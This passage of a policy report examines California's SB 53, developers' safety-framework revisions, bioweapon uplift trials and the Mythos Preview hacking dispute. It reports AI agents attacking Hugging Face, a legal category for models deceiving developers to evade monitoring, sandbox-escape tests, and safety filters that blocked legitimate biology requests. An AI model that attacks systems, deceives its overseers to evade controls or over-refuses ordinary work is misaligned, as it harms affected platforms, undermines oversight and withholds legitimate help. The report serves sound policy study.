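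The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to anyone other than outside testers. Since the law requires summaries, a company can report that a model stayed below a threshold without publishing the questions, scores or expert judgments behind that conclusion. Outsiders can repeat some of the evaluation once the model is public, but they usually cannot test a version without safeguards, which is often needed to find out what the model can do.

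SB 53 has a separate requirement for internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. This could give officials some warning of a system like the fictional Agent-4, which OpenBrain never released. But officials get the company's summary of its own assessment. The company need not tell them how its staff use the models, which is one of the things Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose.

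Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and does harm
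- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these clearly covers near misses. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model and had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would probably not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. This is a strange omission in a law meant to give early warning, because a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt.

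The whistleblower rules define an incident more broadly in one respect, by including thefts of model weights that cause property damage. Their special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not mention journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

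Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming may not be covered. But "illusion" goes too far, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law intact, including the right of other employees to report violations of SB 53 itself.

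Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue to collect a fine. Companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

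### The first year

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a main safety policy and a separate framework written for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. A reader who wants to know what either company has promised now has to compare that company's two documents.

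Developers also keep changing the texts, often without a clear explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks to check whether someone reading only the company's account of a revision would learn of each material change. xAI published no account of its four revisions. The accounts of the other eight failed to clearly identify 64% of the changes. They mentioned the general area of 34% without saying what had changed, and did not mention another 30% at all.

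Google DeepMind had described one dangerous level of capability as accelerating AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. A revision dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". In announcing the revision, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Among the existing commitments that changed, companies weakened three for every one they strengthened. Zhu also found 173 new commitments, and if those count as strengthenings, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu infers no motive from this difference, since the people who write the announcements may simply be proud of what is new.

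The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu was the only human coder and checked the work with versions of Claude. Their codes often differed from the final ones on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but matched much better on whether it had mentioned the change at all.

SB 53 does not seem to have led companies to identify their changes more clearly so far. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed after the law took effect, though this is too few revisions to show a trend. A likely reason is that SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification for a material modification within 30 days, but not a list of what it changed. Readers can compare the two versions themselves if both are available. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December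 2025 and July 2026, and the company withdrew the first three from its website. A changelog remains, but readers can no longer check it against the earlier texts.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In February, it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A promise does not constrain a company much if the company can decide afterward what it meant.

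The accusations from September are simpler. OpenAI's May framework commits it to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three for each of the four dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it still based its approach on its older Preparedness Framework. It had tested both models under that framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers received no assessment of that risk for either model.

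This episode is the best evidence so far that the law can work. An outside group compared two public documents, found that a tier was missing and named the promise that OpenAI appeared to have broken. But the tier would have been OpenAI's own judgment, and the public learns nothing from its absence about whether Astra could escape its developer's control.

Google may also have left a gap in disclosure. Model Republic reported that users appeared to have access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the model's predecessor.

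Attorney General Rob Bonta is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November, he sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

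The state has yet to publish any totals. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will be anonymous and aggregated, and because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous. The first incident report may also omit the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A low total in January would therefore be weak evidence that little went wrong.

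### Who receives the information elsewhere

New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and finds that all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. It also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. Having a dedicated office is an advantage over California, where incident reports go to an agency that mainly handles earthquakes, fires and floods.

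The European Union relies more on its regulator and less on the public. Developers that sign its code of practice give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework, any update to it within five business days, and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to deal with the risks. The AI Office can also request further documents and evaluate models itself, powers that SB 53 does not give California's officials. The code also requires a changelog, though a general description of each change would probably satisfy it.

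The European approach is better for evidence too sensitive to publish, such as details of a weapons test. But outsiders are less likely to spot an omission, so more depends on how skilled and well staffed the AI Office is. A missing risk tier might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had sent its documents only to regulators.

### Whether disclosure rules achieve their aims

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure rules often fall short of their goals in three ways. They studied rules about training data, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the datasets behind generative AI systems. Several of them also worked on the California report, so the criticism comes from people who broadly favor transparency.

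One problem, which they call the specification gap, is that a rule can require the wrong information. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her medical records needs a way to search the dataset, and a statement that it contains some personal information will not help her. SB 53 has almost the same problem. The legislature wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, but a summary of a test result does not let them judge whether the test was any good.

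The enforcement gap, between what a rule demands and what anyone can verify, is often smaller for safety claims than for claims about training data. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so outsiders can rarely confirm a claim about training data by questioning the model. But if a company reports that its public model refuses to help with a certain kind of cyberattack, a researcher can test this by asking the model for help. Safety claims about unreleased models are as hard to verify as claims about training data.

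Finally, Shen and colleagues warn of an impact gap, in which companies publish the information and nothing changes. They cite research on 18 transparency policies, which found that disclosures were often ineffective or even counterproductive. They also cite work arguing that most people neither understand nor use mandatory disclosures. This is the weakest objection to SB 53, because the law needs only a few researchers, journalists and officials who read system cards closely, and the Midas Project's complaints suggest that such readers exist. Their findings may still not lead to action, since only the attorney general can seek the fines.

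Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) focuses on verification, arguing that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough". The first year supports the criticism about verification, because the known accusations came from a nonprofit reading public documents, and a violation that didn't show up in those documents would be much harder to find.

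Defenders of the law mostly reply that it is a first step. Shortly after Newsom signed it, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into law, but not against letting officials inspect the results of whatever tests a company runs.

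*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Ziosi wrote with several people who had worked on the California report, gives the fullest defense of SB 53. It presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, but acknowledges that California still needs stronger independent evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. These are large gaps, and the first two concern the "verify" half of the report's motto.

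Some gaps would be easy to close. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Publishing a marked-up copy would meet most of this need, and Anthropic has done so for five of the seven revisions of its main policy, though not for the largest one. The legislature could also extend incident reports to stolen weights and other near misses. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting.

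Connecting the evidence to a decision would be harder. SB 53 requires annual reports on incidents, whistleblowers and the law's definitions, but none of these reports has to address whether California needs stricter rules. The law also doesn't specify any test result or number of incidents that would lead the legislature to consider stricter rules.

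## Tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Test results showing that an AI model helps people make biological weapons may be more likely than most to persuade a legislature to write stricter rules. The question is factual, the possible harm is enormous, and developers already publish results on it. But people can easily read those results in opposite ways. Leading models outscore human experts on written virology questions, yet in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the work than novices without it. That trial used models from mid-2025. A year later, Anthropic judged that its best model was close to the company's threshold for a model that could replace world-leading specialists.

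### From written questions to the laboratory

These tests try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. Researchers use four main methods, listed here from least to most realistic:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Whether the model knows the facts and can solve short problems | Whether a person could get the right answer out of the model and use it |
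| Probing by experts | Whether the model's help resembles a specialist's, and where it goes wrong | Whether a non-expert could tell its good advice from its bad advice |
| Controlled study of a paper task | Whether people write better plans with the model than without it | Whether the plans would work |
| Controlled trial in a laboratory | Whether people carry out real procedures better with the model | Whether an attacker would have the materials, the patience and the intent |

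Written tests are cheap, and they are the easiest to compare across companies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined model cards and found that written tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some have become much less useful as models have improved. On one widely used virology test, human experts average 22%, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026 and its predecessor scored 48%. Once a model has doubled the experts' score, a further rise is weak evidence of greater danger. Existing tests may also miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work, which is partly why OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a new test in November 2026.

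Having experts probe a model comes closer to real use, but the result depends on who the experts are. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that testers may lack a real attacker's skill or imagination, and that no panel can try every possible misuse. Even a laboratory trial stops well short of an attack, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build and use a weapon.

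### What Anthropic has published

In 2024, Anthropic's evidence came mostly from written tests. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* cited a set of difficult science questions on which the best model's score had risen from 39% to 77% in under a year. Human experts scored 81%. The company wrote that the extra help a frontier model gave, beyond existing software and internet tools, was "still relatively small" but growing rapidly. It gave no figure for that extra help.

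Anthropic had more varied evidence when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) reported written tests, expert probing and uplift trials. Anthropic said only that it could not show the model was below the relevant capability threshold, and it later called the decision precautionary. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the finding sound firmer than it was by describing one result as enough to trigger the safeguards. That result was that Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53, which does not mean it made them 2.53 times as likely to build a weapon.

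Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1, the known-weapons threshold, still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds and covers existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of its hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that more than a dozen experts rated how much it could help people make biological weapons, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have treated a 4 from a third of the experts as a meaningful sign that the model might be able to help with novel weapons. The experts thought the model summarized research very well but had poor judgment, preferring complicated plans to simple ones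 and stating guesses as confidently as established facts.

In a trial conducted on paper, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, and the ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In an earlier trial, ten people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their hours over four days instead of three, and chance can greatly affect the average in groups of ten, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence of differences between the models.

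The average number of mistakes is also a poor guide to how close anyone is to a working protocol. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 18 points are equally hard and independent. If people make *m* mistakes on average, the chance of a flawless protocol is (1 − *m*/18)¹⁸:

| Average mistakes | Chance of a flawless protocol |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
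| 1.8 (the level Anthropic would consider notable) | 15% |

Cutting mistakes by a third makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, though it remains very unlikely. This estimate assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones are not, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. Still, steady improvement in scores could come before a sudden change in what people can do, and a policymaker who saw only the scores might notice that change late.

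The evidence became more worrying in June 2026. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken about 72 working days without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of novel-weapons capability. But every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how far apart they would have been without it. With only six teams, luck could also easily have affected the ranking.

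Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the novel-weapons threshold but had not crossed it. It thought the model was weak at producing original ideas, and noted that the model sometimes went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also admitted that it had no way to check whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic's later verdicts have been similar. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one, and in September it judged Mythos 5.1 the same way, "with some uncertainty". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what score would have crossed it. According to a passage he quotes, graders thought the teams' latest reports would have taken 15 working days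 without the model. The June estimate, for an older model, was 72. The new estimate is much lower because the tasks were different, so readers cannot use the time saved to track progress from June to November.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

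Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Their five tasks modeled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

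| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from AI. The difference in the second row narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference in the third row met it, but when researchers compare many outcomes, one may well do so by chance.

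Other results favored AI more consistently. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterward added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people moderately or helped them substantially.

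Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result is limited evidence. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI group was about 24%. If AI doubled a person's chance of finishing, about two-thirds of finishers should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The result was therefore about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the chance of finishing. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up about 70% confident that AI made no difference, which leaves about a 30% chance that it doubled the chance of finishing.

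The researchers had expected many more novices to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups overestimated how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

Claude Opus 4 was among the models available in the laboratory trial. It improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 in Anthropic's own trial, but access to it and the other models produced no detectable gain in the laboratory trial's main outcome. The tasks and the people differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason to give less weight to uplift measured in written tasks.

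### Why both sides can cite it

Skeptics can point to the main result and to the participants' low opinion of the AI's help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people using AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something or watching it done, and text may convey this badly.

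People who are more worried can cite nearly everything else about the study. Most of its secondary results favored AI, it was too small to rule out a doubling, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) strengthens this reading. Their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

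A better chatbot would change little if novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but if they failed partly because the chatbot gave wrong advice, each new model removes some of the obstacle. Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, and only another trial could show how much it helps.

Before the trial's results appeared, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work for a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do such work, but one success in chemistry is weak evidence about how many people would succeed in biology.

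The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists within two months. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. It also has almost no bearing on the novel-weapons threshold, which concerns teams that already have experts. Quoting only the 5.2% and 6.6%, or only the factor of 1.4, would be accurate but misleading.

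### Who sets the threshold and judges the results

Anthropic sets its own thresholds and changed an important one in 2026. In April, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that this wording, read very literally, already covered that model and many others, and said it would probably revise it. By the end of May, a model had to be able to replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision.

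The wording probably affected the verdict on Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic wrote that the model could likely speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds a lot like significant help. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought it likely that the model had crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger the threshold is meant to identify. In Anthropic's defense, it explained its narrower reading in April, before it published anything about Mythos 5, and the new wording is more precise. But if a law had relied on the company's threshold, the change would have made that law less strict without any vote.

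Anthropic also judges the results, although it has outside experts probe the models and grade some of the work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with the September verdict but found that it depended heavily on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, though it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other dangers. In 2024 Anthropic had asked for a way to verify what developers publish.

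Secrecy makes outside checking harder. Epoch AI found that, except for written tests, developers gave too little information about their biological evaluations for readers to interpret the results. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of a dangerous plan and its mistakes would help people fix those mistakes. For instance, Anthropic reported that all five teams in one Mythos 5 exercise chose the same type of agent, and sensibly did not name it. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest letting an outside assessor see the confidential material and publish conclusions, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports.

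The link between test scores and attacks remains the weakest part of the evidence. An attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, and no test of a model measures that intent. Anthropic supplied some evidence of it in September 2026 with a 154-page report on misuse of its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before release, told The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described the cases more definitely than the "possible efforts" in the Times headline. The report makes it harder to argue that nobody dangerous is interested, but the fact that such people used a model doesn't show that it helped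 them much. The people Weber described are also very different from the undergraduates in the trial.

### Acting without a clear answer

Anthropic puts the burden of proof in different places for its two thresholds. It assumed that Mythos 5 had reached the known-weapons threshold unless it found compelling evidence otherwise. For the novel-weapons threshold, it looked for reasons why the model fell short and found some.

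*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* explains why the second approach tends to produce reassuring verdicts even when everyone is honest. To conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, a company needs evidence for nearly every step of making a weapon, which it cannot ethically collect, while one missing step is enough to conclude that the model has not. The post proposes earlier warning levels based on what a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. Companies would commit in advance to the safeguards that each level triggers.

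Anthropic has taken precautions without waiting for conclusive test results. It released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology, and offered the less restricted version to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current models. Someone who knows only that these models have not crossed the novel-weapons threshold would underestimate the company's concern.

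The burden of these precautions falls mostly on people doing legitimate work. Mowshowitz estimated in June that Fable 5's filters for biology, hacking and AI development together stopped about 5% of ordinary requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August because so many were false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. If the looser filters still catch nearly all the dangerous requests, the original ones blocked legitimate work unnecessarily. Judging this requires figures on how many dangerous requests get through, which tests of the model's knowledge and counts of blocked questions don't provide.

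Bioweapons filters also work only when they are on. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its filters had been off for some of its contractors for eleven months, a period covering 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That fact may be more useful than any of the test scores to a legislature deciding whether to rely on voluntary precautions, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it themselves.

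## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over its hacking ability

Hacking ability is easier to test than help with biological weapons, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Skeptics suspected the company was exaggerating. Within about two months, outside evidence had largely confirmed that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws. It is still unclear whether the model was also much better at finding them.

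### What Anthropic published

On April 7, Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages, a separate risk report, a technical post about flaws the model had found, and a launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, as would more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

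Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and called Mythos Preview a leap. Finding a flaw often means discovering a weakness that the program's developers do not know about. Exploiting it means using that weakness, for instance to take control of the machine. An attacker who wants to use a new flaw needs both skills.

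| Document | Evidence on finding flaws | Evidence on exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement and technical post | A count of "thousands" of serious flaws, with details of a few that developers had already patched | Descriptions of some working exploits |
| System card | A test of reproducing known flaws from a description | Tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, and outsiders' tests on simulated networks |
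| Risk report | None | None |

The patched flaws are the easiest part to check. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. But more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, according to a daily.dev summary of the technical post, and describing those would have helped attackers.

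For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match would prove that Anthropic had written the description by April 7, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model had found it without help.

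Anthropic devoted seven pages of the system card to hacking. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on Firefox with the browser's main defenses removed, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes and told it to turn one into a working exploit. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic took those out, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across the two versions of the test, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

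The card also summarized tests by unnamed outside testers. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete their simulated attack on a company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software).

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does not support the hacking claims, because it assesses harm the model might cause by acting against its developer's intentions and explicitly excludes deliberate misuse by people. Its risk rating, "very low, but higher than for previous models", therefore does not cover criminals who use the model to break into a hospital. The report considers hacking skill only because it would also help a misaligned model get around restrictions.

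Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic used the framework to assess risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and the automation of AI research, and concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". It restricted access because of a danger outside those categories, so nobody could have predicted the decision by studying the framework. Anthropic had been using early versions internally since February 24, six weeks before it published the card.

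### The skeptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies' claims, bet in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say." He recommended an explanation by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. He also quoted a friend in the field who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. The friend's main complaint was that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that nobody could evaluate for themselves.

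This was a fair description of the evidence in April. Anthropic said that the model had found nearly all the flaws described in its technical post without human steering, but readers had to take its word for that. The objection shows that the claim was hard to verify, but not that it was false.

Another friend of Marcus's thought it was impossible to tell real concern from fear used as marketing. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for making powerful models, but it also gave up whatever it could have earned from a general release, so its incentives are weak evidence for either explanation.

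The startup AISLE offered more specific evidence, claiming that even some small open models, which anyone can download and run, could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If so, many defenders could use cheap tools to search for similar flaws in parallel. But recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, because a search also has to go through a great deal of code without flaws.

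Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 sections and ten of them contain a serious flaw. One model recognizes nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the sound sections, which gives reviewers about 500 false alarms. A second model recognizes the same nine but flags only 0.05% of the sound sections, which gives them about five. The two models would score equally on a test that included only the ten flawed sections, but the second would leave reviewers with far less work.

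Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. This is good evidence that the model does not find serious flaws in every program it examines.

The curl result is weaker evidence about how the model compares with earlier ones. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. If those scanners had found nearly all the flaws, even a far better model would have had little left to report. The result also isn't evidence about exploitation, the skill that worried Anthropic most.

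Some skeptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, especially for a model with safeguards. The similar scores were a stronger argument, and no one answered it well until outside testers did.

### The British institute's tests

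AISI, the British institute, published its own results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

The other kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

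AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one, so the test probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. But the model was still making progress when it reached its computing limit, so a better-funded attacker might have gotten further.

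The tests also clarified one of Anthropic's findings. The system card treated the model's failure on the industrial simulation as a limit on how much it had improved. The model also failed to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so that failure shows little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes about 18% of the time by luck. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation, since no model had completed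 that range before.

### Harder tests of exploitation

On May 22, five researchers writing for Anthropic conceded that when the company announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported results on two new academic tests and an updated one that Anthropic had helped to develop:

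| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
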